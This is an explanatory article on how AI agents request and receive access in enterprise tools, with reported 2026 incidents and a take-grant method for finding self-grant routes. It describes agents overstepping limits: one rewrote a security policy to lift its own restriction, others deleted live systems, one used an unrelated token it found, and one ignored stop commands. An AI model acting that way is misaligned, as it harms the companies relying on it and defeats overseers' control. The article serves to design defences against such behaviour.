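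Connectors also have no setting for which folders or records Claude can reach. An admin can limit a key to certain websites, paths and methods, for example to allow reading but not deleting. These limits control which functions Claude can call, but not the records it receives. To limit Claude to the orders and refunds tables, the database administrator has to restrict the account itself.

By default, Claude doesn't answer in a channel that includes an outside guest. If an admin chooses the "Channel only" setting, Claude answers there without the access it inherits from the rest of the company, but guests can still have it use connectors attached directly to that channel. The same applies to channels shared with another company, so an admin who attaches the sales database to such a channel is sharing it with that company's employees.

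### Why Anthropic chose this model, and Curity's objection

Anthropic gives two reasons for not having Claude act with the permissions of the person asking. First, agents now schedule their own work and respond to events long after the person who set the task has logged off. Second, several people often direct the same work. If three engineers and a product manager are fixing a fault together in one thread, no single person's permissions are right for the whole task.

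Giving Claude its own accounts avoids that choice. It also keeps employees' personal credentials out of the shared work, so a colleague can't reach someone's private files through the channel. When the company wants to end Claude's access, it can revoke one identity without searching through dozens of employees' accounts.

Curity, which sells software for managing access to applications, accepts both reasons. Its *AI Agent Access Control* agrees that an agent needs its own identity, but objects that Claude's permissions are standing access, with keys that remain valid between tasks. It also objects that the connected systems can't identify who asked, so they can't apply a rule such as "only finance staff may see refunds". Curity has a commercial interest in the comparison because its own product issues short-lived access for each interaction and puts both the user's and the agent's identity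 in one token.

Some of Curity's criticism goes too far. An admin can remove one credential from one channel, although Curity says that access ends only when a company revokes the whole identity. Curity is also wrong that nothing evaluates individual requests, because the proxy checks every outgoing call against the admin's list and Anthropic has a second model review each action before Claude takes it.

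The objection about the asker's identity is stronger. Neither of those checks tests whether the temporary worker could have opened the refunds table himself. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem in a new setting, because Claude has its own authority and uses it for whoever gives it a task. Anthropic plans a user-level check to address the same problem, which suggests that it also sees a gap there.

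Anthropic has since partly addressed this by letting Claude use a member's personal connectors, such as her calendar, for her own tasks in a channel. The first time a task needs one, Claude shows a prompt that only she can see. She can allow the access, allow it but review every result before it appears, or refuse. Anthropic says that Claude then works with her permissions and records the work under her name. If she saves her choice, later tasks start without a prompt. The shared connectors still give everyone the same access.

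Curity's approach has its own difficulty with unattended work. If the finance agent runs its check at three in the morning, no user is making the request, so the company has to decide whose permissions apply. It could use the permissions of the analyst who scheduled the check, but the check might then stop working when she changes teams.

Until the user-level check arrives, a company can follow another of Anthropic's suggestions and limit each channel's access to what its least-privileged member may see. Nobody can then use Claude to see data they aren't allowed to see, but the agent becomes less useful in channels whose members have different permissions, and someone has to review the settings when a new person joins. The suggestion fits poorly with the same article's claim that teams get the most from Claude when they grant generous access at the start and cut it back later. The article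 also recommends starting in a few channels and adding access "one deliberate grant at a time". Adding access gradually is safer for data like the refunds table, because cutting back access later can't make people forget what they have already read.

What an agent can reach through a connector on claude.ai depends on whose account it uses. An Owner makes the connector available to the company and then to particular groups. Each member normally has to connect her own account, though a company can do this centrally for some connectors. Claude inherits the member's permissions in the connected system, so the Owner's approval doesn't let her read any new records. Anthropic tells companies to send requests for new connectors to a named access owner. It also suggests that the person responsible for the data's risk separately approve write access, since Claude could then change or overwrite records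 in the member's name.

### Microsoft Entra's three routes

Microsoft Entra, an identity management service, treats an agent's access more like an employee's. It groups permissions into access packages, which people request as a unit. A finance package might include membership in the group that can read the two sales tables. A policy on each package sets who may request it, who must approve it, and how long the access lasts.

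An agent identity, meaning an account that belongs to the agent and not to a person, can get a package in three ways:

- The agent submits the request itself, through Entra's programming interface.
- Its sponsor, the person answerable for the agent, submits the request for it.
- An administrator assigns the package directly.

The first is "draft and submit", except that the request is in the agent's own name, not the analyst's. In the second, the request is in a person's name, and the sponsor could still use a draft the agent wrote. In the third, nobody submits a request, and the administrator's own decision is the only check.

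A policy can require one to three stages of approval. For the finance package, the sales manager might approve first and a data protection officer second. If nobody decides in time, Entra denies the request.

The policy's author can also switch approval off. Entra then grants the package to any eligible requester who asks for it. If the policy also lets agents request the package, the result is "approval by policy", and no person looks at the agent's request. A company that wants human approval has to check each package's policy, because approval can be on for one package and off for another.

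When access is close to its end date, the sponsor can request an extension if the policy allows it. A separate setting determines whether the extension needs approval. If that setting is off, the ninety days of access that the sales manager approved could become a hundred and eighty without him seeing a second request.

### Agents with administration tools

An agent can also reach an identity system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called an MCP server offers the agent a list of tools, and that list largely determines which steps the agent can take.

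Okta, an identity company, released an open-source MCP server in 2025. The administrative tools in that release cover users, groups, applications, sign-in policies and logs, and one of them adds a user to a group. Many companies assign applications by group, so an agent that adds an employee to the "sales-readers" group grants that employee access to the group's applications without an approval step.

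Okta's protection depends on which permissions the company gives the server's credential. A credential that can read groups but not manage them would let an agent find the right group for a request without being able to add anyone to it. The finance team's drafting agent needs only read permission.

Permit.io, which sells software for managing permissions in applications, has an MCP server with tools that let an agent create access requests, list pending ones, and approve or deny them. A company can use these tools soundly by having an agent file a request for the analyst and later pass on the sales manager's decision. But if one agent has all of the tools and a credential with authority to approve, it can create a request and approve it a second later. An auditor who checked only that the log contained a request and an approval would find nothing wrong.

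Companies can avoid this by giving the drafting agent only the tools for creating and listing requests. The approver can use a separate screen, or a separate agent session that runs under the approver's own identity and requires a confirmation the agent can't produce. Hiding the approval tool from the model isn't enough if the agent's credential can still approve requests, since an agent that can run code could call the service directly.

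### Access rules kept as code

Some companies keep their access rules in text files, alongside their software. To change someone's access, a person or an agent edits the file and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can read and discuss. After a reviewer approves it, somebody merges the change into the official version, and an automated program updates the real permissions to match. The finance team's request might look like this, with a plus sign before each new line:

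```diff
 finance-agent:
+  database: sales
+  tables: [orders, refunds]
+  access: read
+  expires: 2027-03-04
```

The pull request is both the draft and the submission. The approver sees the exact lines that will change, so nobody has to copy the agent's proposal into a form. The automated program is the provisioning service. The agent can't use that program's power to change permissions as long as the agent can't merge changes or edit the program.

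A reviewer who isn't used to these files may not realize how much access a line grants. "Sales" might mean one database in this file and a group of nine in another. The lines also don't include a reason, so the agent has to explain why it needs access in the pull request's description. The sales manager has to be willing to work in a tool made for programmers.

GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, launched its Copilot agent in May 2025 with a rule that the person who asks Copilot for a pull request can't approve it. The rule treats that person and the agent as one party, because otherwise an employee could get around a two-person requirement by asking for a change and then approving it as though a colleague had written it.

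The rule helps only where the repository requires an approval before merging. Without that requirement, anyone with permission to merge can put the new access into effect alone. Another repository setting cancels an approval when someone adds further changes. Companies that keep access rules as code should turn it on, because it does part of what approval binding does.

### The products compared by step

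The table assumes that the company uses each product as described above. The last column identifies who or what changes the permission.

| Product and route | Draft | Submit | Approve | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag, connector added directly | Admin, perhaps after Claude names what is missing | No separate step | The same admin | Claude Tag, when the admin saves |
| Claude Tag, setup link | Admin starts the form | Colleague who holds the key | Admin | Claude Tag, after approval |
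| claude.ai, request button | Member | Member | Owner | claude.ai |
| Entra, agent's request | Agent | Agent | One to three stages, or none | Entra |
| Entra, sponsor's request | Sponsor or agent | Sponsor | One to three stages, or none | Entra |
| Entra, direct assignment | Administrator | No separate step | The same administrator | Entra |
| Okta's server, with permission to manage groups | Agent | No separate step | Nobody | Agent, through Okta |
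| Permit.io's server, with all request tools | Agent | Agent | A person, or the agent if its credential allows | Permit.io |
| Access rules as code | Agent | Agent | Reviewer other than the person who asked | Automated program, after a person merges |

### Does a person need to submit the request?

In several of these products, an agent can submit a request, but a person must approve it. This prevents the agent from granting itself access, provided the approver is independent and the agent can't act as the approver. The main argument for also requiring a human submitter is therefore that it would improve the quality of the requests that reach the approver.

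The sales manager can judge whether the refunds table is sensitive and whether ninety days is reasonable, but the analyst is more likely to know whether the monthly totals would be enough. If the agent submits the request alone, the sales manager has only the agent's explanation to rely on.

If the requester is a named person, such as an analyst, the approver can ask her why a check needs customer names, and she can admit that it doesn't. An agent can also answer, but it may simply justify the plan it has already chosen. If the access later turns out to be unnecessary, the company can ask the analyst why she requested it.

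The human submitter also filters out needless requests. An agent can write a request in seconds, so little limits how many it writes, but each one takes up the approver's time. Suppose the finance agent drafts thirty requests a month, and the analyst would drop twelve because the team already has the data or no longer needs it. If she spends one minute on each draft and the sales manager spends five on each request, her half hour saves him an hour. He also has eighteen requests to read instead of thirty, so he may read them more carefully. If she would drop only three, her half hour saves him fifteen minutes, and the step takes more time than it saves.

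The main drawback is delay. If the agent finds at nine in the evening that it lacks access to a table it needs, its request can't reach the sales manager until the analyst returns in the morning. This hardly matters for a quarterly check, since the sales manager has gone home too. It matters more when the approver is on call and the requester isn't, as during an overnight failure. It also matters for agents that run for months without anyone directing them, because there may be no analyst to ask. Entra formally gives that role to a sponsor, but a sponsor responsible for forty agents may know little about any one task.

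Copying by hand is a separate problem, and a company can avoid it. In Claude Tag, Claude names the blocked website and an admin types it into a form. Anthropic notes in its troubleshooting advice that "www.example.com" and "example.com" are different websites, and that some services need a different address for each region. An admin who copies the wrong address will leave the agent blocked, and one who gets impatient may allow every website instead.

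A person can submit a request without retyping anything. In Vuppala's design, the agent fills in the request and Emily confirms it, which takes her a few seconds. Claude Tag already handles plugins in a similar way, with a proposal from Claude and a "Confirm" button. This avoids a slow form while still preventing the agent from filing requests on its own. But Emily may press the button without reading, in which case the request would carry her name even though she hadn't judged whether it should be made.

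An agent should not submit a request in the analyst's name without showing it to her. The sales manager would see her name and assume she had checked the need, so he might check less himself. If a company lets agents submit requests, each request should be under the agent's own identity, with a separate field for the person whose task led to it. The sales manager then knows he is the first person to read it.

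Waiting for a human to submit a request seems worthwhile when it would create standing access, include permission to change data, or open data to a whole channel. A mistaken grant of this kind can do harm for months, while a night's wait usually does little. An agent could reasonably submit by itself when the access is narrow, ends within days and repeats something the same approver has allowed before. Even then, the company should cap the agent's open requests so that it can't send them faster than the approver can read them.

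## What has happened when agents could change permissions?

Rules about who submits and who approves protect a company only if an agent without access has to ask for it. Four incidents that became public between February and April 2026 did not follow that pattern. In one, an agent reportedly rewrote the rule that was blocking it, which is a self-grant. In two others, agents deleted live systems using existing permissions. In the fourth, an employee followed an agent's wrong advice and exposed restricted data to colleagues. These failures need different controls, even though journalists have called several of the agents "rogue". Requiring approval for new access helps with only some of them.

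### An agent that rewrote the policy in its way

George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described the self-grant at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco on 24 March 2026. RSAC (2026) advertised his twenty-minute keynote as revealing "three critical failures happening now". According to VentureBeat (2026), Kurtz said that a chief executive's agent at a Fortune 50 company lacked the permission it needed to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. No attacker had taken control of the agent. Every identity check passed, and the company found the change by accident.

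Kurtz didn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story, and reporters who covered the keynote tell it differently. In VentureBeat's version, the security policy was an obstacle the agent met while doing another job. In SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026), the company fed the policy to the agent, which promptly rewrote it to get around the guardrails. That sounds more like the company gave the agent the policy to work on, in which case the agent may also have had permission to edit it. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors agents, which gave Kurtz a reason to pick a dramatic example. His story is useful as a description of a fault that can occur, but it doesn't show how often it does.

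VentureBeat's version, in which the agent lacked a permission but still passed every check, makes sense if two permissions were involved. The agent didn't have permission to make the repair, but it could edit the policy that sets who may make such repairs. Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara is in the same position, since he isn't on the access list but can change it. On this reading, the checks passed because the identity system correctly recognised the agent and correctly found that it could edit the policy.

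The agent worked out what access it needed, which is roughly what a draft contains, and then granted itself that access without submitting a request or getting approval. Vuppala's test agent tried to do the same when it called the permission endpoint.

Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that an agent acting for someone should never have more privileges than that person. This upper limit is sensible, but it might not have helped here. If the agent used the chief executive's account, and that account could edit security policy, the agent was within the limit when it rewrote the rule. An agent needs fewer privileges than its user when the user can change access rules.

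VentureBeat also compared the agent-security products that vendors announced around the conference and found that none had a ready-made feature for detecting an agent that rewrites its own policy. CrowdStrike's sensor records which process changed which file, so it could reveal such an edit, but it had no rule specifically for detecting one. Even a good alert would come only after the agent had gained its new access, and the agent might already have used it.

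Kurtz also described a group of a hundred agents working in Slack. One found a defect in some code and posted about it. Another, "Agent 12", made the fix without a person approving that change, and the human team learned of it afterwards. Nothing in VentureBeat's account suggests that Agent 12 lacked permission to change the code, so it doesn't appear to have granted itself access.

### Damage with permissions that already existed

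In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent was involved. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

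Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the Financial Times that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries.

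The two sides disagree more sharply about a second outage. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants, had been involved in it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder also quotes a narrower denial, that the event didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", which doesn't rule out an internal failure.

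The accounts of the December incident largely agree, though. Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", so it accepts that they were. An engineer's role had too many permissions, and Kiro could use all of them. The accounts still differ on who or what was to blame. Amazon's version is more useful for anyone designing access controls, because a company can correct a role more easily than a model's judgment.

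Amazon's comparison with other tools is less convincing. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that step into it, and a colleague can read the script before it runs, whereas Kiro chose to delete the environment while it was working. An engineer who lends his permissions to an agent therefore approves actions that he hasn't seen and that may not have been planned yet.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference was deleted before staff were due to discuss the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it. Early drafts of incident reports are often wrong, so the deletion doesn't show what caused any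 of the outages, but the original wording suggests that people inside Amazon had seen a pattern worth raising.

None of these reports says that Kiro changed its own permissions or anyone else's. The missing step was a second person's approval of the deletion. Somebody should also have noticed earlier that the role was too broad. Amazon points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action and that users configure which actions it can take. But that prompt goes to the engineer who set the task. He and the agent count as one party, so his approval isn't an independent check.

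After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. What the peer reviews also matters. A colleague who approves an engineer's role might notice that it is too broad, but he won't see what Kiro later does with it. If he has to approve each major change, he will see a proposal to delete the environment and can ask why a smaller repair wouldn't work.

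The finance team's request process has the same limit. The sales manager can approve read access to two tables, and a provisioning service can grant exactly that. But if the agent's account still has an old role that lets it delete tables, neither step will reveal it, because the role isn't part of the request.

### A token that could do more than its owner knew

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder says he didn't know the permission involved existed, whereas in AWS's case somebody could have looked up what the engineer's role allowed.

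According to Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do that, it searched the code and found an API token, a key for calling Railway's service, in a file unrelated to its task.

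Deleting the volume erased both the live database and the recent backups. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the deletion took a single command and nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old, so rental companies were missing reservations and customer records during a weekend. Crane describes a thirty-hour crisis. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups, according to Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

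PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom web domains. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane says that Railway's page for creating tokens gave no warning that the same token could also delete production volumes. He says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known this. Crane is a customer who holds Railway partly responsible, but the deletion itself suggests that he is right about what the token could do.

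The agent's reasons are much less certain. Crane presented the agent's explanation as a written confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises readers to treat the details with caution because some come from the chatbot. When someone asks a model why it did something, it generates new text after the event, which may be accurate but isn't a log. Railway's records could show which token was used for the call and when, but not whether the agent was acting on the assumption, for instance, that the volume was used only for testing.

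The agent did not grant itself access, because the token already had the authority and any program that could read the file could use it. PocketOS had in effect given its coding agent standing access to delete the live database, although nobody there had requested or approved it. Even if the company had had a process for access requests with an independent approver and a separate provisioning service, the agent would not have needed to use it.

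The approval was missing earlier, when someone at PocketOS created the token. If that person had needed to submit a request listing what the token could do, an approver might have asked why a key for web domains could also delete storage. But the approver could have caught this only if Railway had displayed the full list. An approver who saw only "token for custom domains" would probably have agreed, and the check that the grant matched the approval would have relied on a description that didn't mention deleting storage.

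Railway could also have refused the deletion until a person confirmed it, but Crane says its interface required no confirmation. A second call with the same token wouldn't have been enough, because the agent could have made that call too. The confirmation would have had to be something the agent couldn't supply, like the passkey signature that Vuppala wants for riskier requests.

### An employee who followed an agent's advice

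At Meta in March 2026, a person made the access change. The other cases might suggest a rule that agents may advise but only people may change access, but that rule would have allowed the change at Meta.

A software engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see the answer. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours people at Meta could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Information first reported the incident, based on internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it.

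Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that a human could have given the same bad advice. A footer labelled the answer as coming from a bot, and the employee's own reply in the thread showed that they knew this. Clayton said that the incident would have been avoided if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks", and that nobody had mishandled user data. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access, and mentions that Meta's internal report listed further causes, without specifying them.

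The engineer never approved the agent's post. An approval prompt for that single action might have kept the advice off the forum, although the engineer could have read it, found it plausible and posted it himself. Approval of the change that exposed the data is a separate question. There is no description of that change in the published accounts, and no mention of whether a second person reviewed it.

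Clayton is right that a colleague could have made the same mistake, but this weakens the argument that human action is a sufficient safeguard. The employee had the power to change who could see the data and used it based on analysis that wasn't their own. If the person who makes a change relies on the agent to know what the change will do, that person is only giving permission, based on the agent's judgment.

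The footer didn't help much either. The employee could see from it that a bot had written the advice, but would still have had to test the advice to know whether it was correct, and testing is tedious when an answer looks competent and somebody is waiting for a fix.

An independent approver might have caught the problem, but only if someone had sent them the change. Suppose the sales database's administrator asks an agent why queries to the archived refunds fail, and the agent tells him to let the archive inherit its settings from the folder above. He does, and the error disappears, but everyone in the company who can read the parent folder can now read the refunds. He thinks of the change as a repair, so nobody drafts an access request and the sales manager has nothing to review. Companies can easily overlook indirect routes like this when they decide which changes need approval.

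### Which failures can an approval gate prevent?

An approval gate here means that the provisioning service grants a permission only after an independent party has approved it, and that there is no other way to make the same change. It works well against self-grants but much less well against the other failures.

| Failure | Incident | Can a gate on new access prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-grant | Kurtz's rewritten policy | Yes, if the agent can't edit the policy outside the gate |
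| Misuse of access already held | Kiro at AWS, Cursor at PocketOS | No, though it can keep future grants narrow |
| Person acting on bad advice | Meta | Sometimes, if the change reaches an approver who can see its effect |

Kurtz's company may well have had a form for requesting access, but a form doesn't stop an agent from changing permissions if the agent can edit the policy file. The protection has to apply where the policy is stored, so that the system blocks the agent's edit whether or not the agent has read the company's rules.

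The approval gate reduces misuse only by limiting the size of the grants that pass through it. If an approver limits an agent to reading two tables for ninety days, the agent can't later delete them by mistake. The gate doesn't affect roles and tokens that existed before it did. A company that introduces approval for new requests in January still has all of its December permissions and has to review them separately. It may also need a person to approve certain single actions, such as deleting a database, even when the agent has valid access.

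An agent's bad advice can get through human approval in two ways. The change may not look like a grant of access, as with the refunds archive, or the same agent may have given the approver the same wrong explanation. A list of the people who would gain access, generated by the application itself, is more useful to the approver. Even someone who doesn't understand the setting would find it hard to misread "Four hundred employees will be able to read this folder."

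A gate could also make misuse more likely, because a blocked agent may keep working on its task and look for a way around the block. Kurtz's agent reportedly rewrote the policy after finding that it lacked a permission, and PocketOS's agent searched for a token after its credentials failed. Two stories are thin evidence, and one of them can't be checked, but a company that adds more refusals should expect its agents to try to get around some of them.

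This is a reason to remove spare credentials from agent-readable files before the company tightens access, rather than to refuse less. It is also a reason to give the agent something legitimate to do after a refusal, such as drafting a request and reporting that the task is waiting.

### Why instructions to the model aren't enough

The easiest response to these incidents would be to add a line to the agent's instructions forbidding it to change permissions, use credentials it wasn't given or delete live data. This probably helps, but there is good evidence that agents sometimes act against clear instructions.

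In February 2026, Summer Yue, a head of safety in Meta's AI division, asked an agent on OpenClaw, an open-source platform, to sort through her inbox. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the agent deleted emails although she had clearly told it not to, and ignored her commands to stop. Yue described this herself on X. She presumably knows how to instruct a model, so poor wording is an unlikely explanation. SaaStr's repeated instructions to freeze its code failed in much the same way.

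An instruction not to change permissions is only one part of the text that shapes the model's next step. An agent that has a permission-editing tool and a working credential can still make the forbidden call at any step.

A reliability that sounds excellent for a conversation can be poor for access control, because small chances of a breach add up. Suppose an agent meets 2,000 obstacles a year that it could get around by changing a permission, and it obeys the rule against doing so 99.9 percent of the time. If the occasions are independent, the chance of a year without a breach is 0.999^2000, or about 14 percent. These figures are invented, and real failures may cluster, since one misleading document can cause the same breach every time the agent reads it.

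The agent also has to recognise that the rule applies. "Never grant access" clearly covers a tool called "grant access", but its application is less clear when the agent is correcting a configuration file, fixing a broken policy or replacing a storage volume that it takes for a test copy. Adding examples to the instruction helps with the cases that somebody has thought of. Over a long session, the agent's software may also shorten earlier text to make room for new text, so that the model no longer has the full rule.

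Zaitsev told VentureBeat that deception is an inherent property of language, so security tools can't conclusively determine what an agent intends, but they can observe what it does. His company sells a product built on that idea, but the reasoning is sound. It also supports Vuppala's choice to have the application check who is calling rather than why.

A technical check can also fail, as AWS's access controls did because of a badly configured role. But an administrator can read the role and remove the excess permission, and the system will then refuse the same call every time. Nobody can predict everything a model will do by reading its instructions.

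Companies experienced with agents have had this problem too. By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported that some of their own agents had acted outside their authorised scope, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*.

Instructions are still worth writing because an agent can learn from them where to find the request form, which details an approver needs and when to stop and ask. An agent that follows them will make fewer calls that the application has to refuse, so the remaining refusals will be easier to investigate. If the agent ignores them, the company will probably lose some time and perhaps get a badly written request, but it should not lose data.

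Telling an agent to stop is also just an instruction, and Yue's failed as the first one had. A company needs a way to end an agent's access that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions, such as cancelling its credential at the service it is calling. This is much easier if the agent has its own account. If it is using an engineer's role, as Kiro reportedly was, cutting it off may also lock out the person trying to repair the damage.

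## How can an organisation check that an agent cannot grant itself access?

Suppose the finance agent has its own account, which has no permission to change who can read the sales database. An administrator who checks the account will find nothing wrong, but the agent may still be able to get into the database by changing something else that determines who has access.

The agent's settings may list the tools it can use and the actions it has to ask about. If it can edit these settings, it can give itself a new tool or switch off a prompt. If a policy file sets out who can read which tables, permission to edit the file is in effect permission to grant access, as was reportedly the case for the chief executive's agent that Kurtz described. Anyone who can replace the provisioning service's code can also make it grant access without an approval.

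None of these permissions has the word "grant" in its name, so removing the "grant" permission leaves them all in place. The company has to trace what the agent can change, what those things control, and whether any of it could give the agent access to the sales database.

### The safety question

Researchers use the term "safety question" for whether a given party can ever obtain a given right, starting from today's permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) defined it precisely in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model is a table with a row for each active party, such as a running program, and a column for each thing a party might have rights over. Each cell lists the rights that the row's party has over the column's thing.

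A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then takes a few simple steps, such as adding a right, deleting one, or creating a new party. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

The starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands would put that right in a cell that didn't have it before. By this definition almost every useful system is unsafe, because owners share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing the trusted parties from the table before running the test. The sales manager can let the finance agent into his database, so the company would remove him from the table and check whether the agent could still get in.

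Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses the table of permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They represent each square of the tape by a party in the table, use ownership to put the squares in order, and record the symbols and the machine's current state as rights. The commands then change these rights exactly as the machine would change its tape, and create a new party whenever the machine needs another square.

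A particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

The proof relies on commands being able to create an unlimited number of new parties. If no command can create anything, the table has a finite number of possible states, and a program could in principle try them all. Harrison and colleagues show that even then the problem belongs to a class that probably takes exponential time, so the check could become too slow to be practical as the table grows. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about systems whose commands each carry out a single step, but the general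 theorem still holds.

The theorem rules out a tool that gives the right answer for every possible permission system, but a company may still be able to prove that its own finance agent can't reach its own sales database. Harrison and colleagues compare the theorem to a result about programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people can write a grammar for one language and prove that it isn't. Checking tends to get harder as administrators add their own rules for changing permissions, such as scripts that run whenever someone joins a group, so it helps to keep such rules few and simple.

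### Why the take-grant model is quick to check

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, worked with a model that has only a few fixed rules. It is a graph, in which arrows connect parties and things, and the label on each arrow lists rights. Two of the rights are special, "take" and "grant". Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing the graph:

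- **Take:** a party with "take" over something can acquire any right that thing has.
- **Grant:** a party with "grant" over something can give it any right the party has.
- **Create:** a party can create a new party or thing and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a party can give up rights it has over something.

If no chain of "take" and "grant" arrows connects two parts of the graph, these rules can never connect them, however many new nodes the parties create. A program can therefore answer the safety question by looking for a suitable chain between the agent and someone who has the right, without trying every possible sequence of changes. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows in the graph.

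Bishop's *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* states that rights can travel backwards along a "take" or "grant" arrow if both parties cooperate. Suppose a coding agent has "take" over the finance agent but not the other way round, and the finance agent wants a right that the coding agent holds. The finance agent creates a folder, over which it has both "take" and "grant". The coding agent takes the "grant" right over the folder from the finance agent and uses it to copy its own right to the folder. The finance agent then takes that right from the folder. Two AI agents could cooperate like this without anyone planning it, for instance after reading the same misleading document.

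The check is fast, but the model cannot express a condition such as "only after the sales manager approves". In the model he is one more party who might cooperate, so the check will report a danger even if he would always refuse. The company has to remove him from the model before running the check, as Harrison and colleagues recommend.

*Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the take-grant model, with some extensions, can find security flaws in existing computer systems. Sandhu (1991) showed that the broader Schematic Protection Model covers take-grant and several other models, and can still be checked efficiently in those cases.

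### A worked example with six nodes

Suppose the company keeps a settings file that lists which version of each internal program it runs. The finance agent can edit the file because it maintains a small reporting script. A deployment service reads the file and installs the versions it lists, including new versions of the provisioning service.

```
finance agent --edits--> settings file --directs--> deployment service
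      |                                                    |
   requests                                         replaces code of
      |                                                    |
      v                                                    v
  approver ----------------approves-----------> provisioning service

|

changes access to

|

v

sales database
```

The graph has no arrow from the finance agent to the provisioning service or the database, so the agent can't make a grant directly. To look for an indirect route, the company deletes the approver from the graph and follows the remaining arrows from the agent.

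The agent can edit the settings file, which determines what the deployment service installs. The deployment service can replace the provisioning service's code, and the provisioning service can change access to the database. The agent could therefore get access to the database without approval.

In the take-grant model, each of the first three arrows is a "take" right, because whoever controls a program can use that program's rights. The agent applies the take rule three times and gains the right to change access to the database. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of parties who must act for a right to spread, which he calls the conspiracy. Here that number is one, because the agent can take every step itself. It would be two if an engineer had to start each deployment by hand. A company with many such routes could begin with those that need only the agent.

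Deleting the provisioning service along with the approver would be a mistake. The service acts only on recorded approvals, but someone could change its code so that it no longer does. If the service were deleted, the search would find no route and the company would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

The company now removes the finance agent's permission to edit the settings file, but still lets it read the file. It also moves the reporting script's version number to a separate file that controls nothing else. When the company runs the search again, the search stops at once because the agent can't change anything on the route. With the approver back in the graph, the agent can reach the database only by sending a request and having it approved.

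The company could instead have stopped the deployment service from replacing the provisioning service's code. This would also block anyone else who can edit the settings file, such as the marketing team's agent. But engineers would need another way to update the provisioning service, and the finance agent would still control every other program on the list. To choose between the two fixes, the company can search backwards from the database to find everyone who could reach it without the approver. Removing the finance agent's edit permission is enough if it is the only one, but if there are twenty, it makes more sense to cut the route near the database.

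Each new grant adds an arrow, so an earlier test result may no longer be true. Harrison and colleagues suggest entering a proposed right in the table and running the test before granting it. The company could do the same whenever someone requests access. A request to edit a settings file looks minor, but an approver would judge it differently if the screen also showed that this permission leads to control of the sales database.

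### Protecting the agent's own settings

The same graph should include the files that control the agent itself. PegasusAI Studio protects the agent's configuration by requiring the agent to ask before it writes outside the user's workflow and data folders. This rule also covers the shell profile, a file of commands that runs when the user opens a terminal. Thareja and colleagues point out that a write there could alter the agent's permission settings too.

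The rule is based on a file's location, so nobody has to predict what a particular edit will do. An agent might have a good reason to change its configuration, such as correcting the address of a documentation server, but the same edit could also remove a prompt, so the user has to review both changes.

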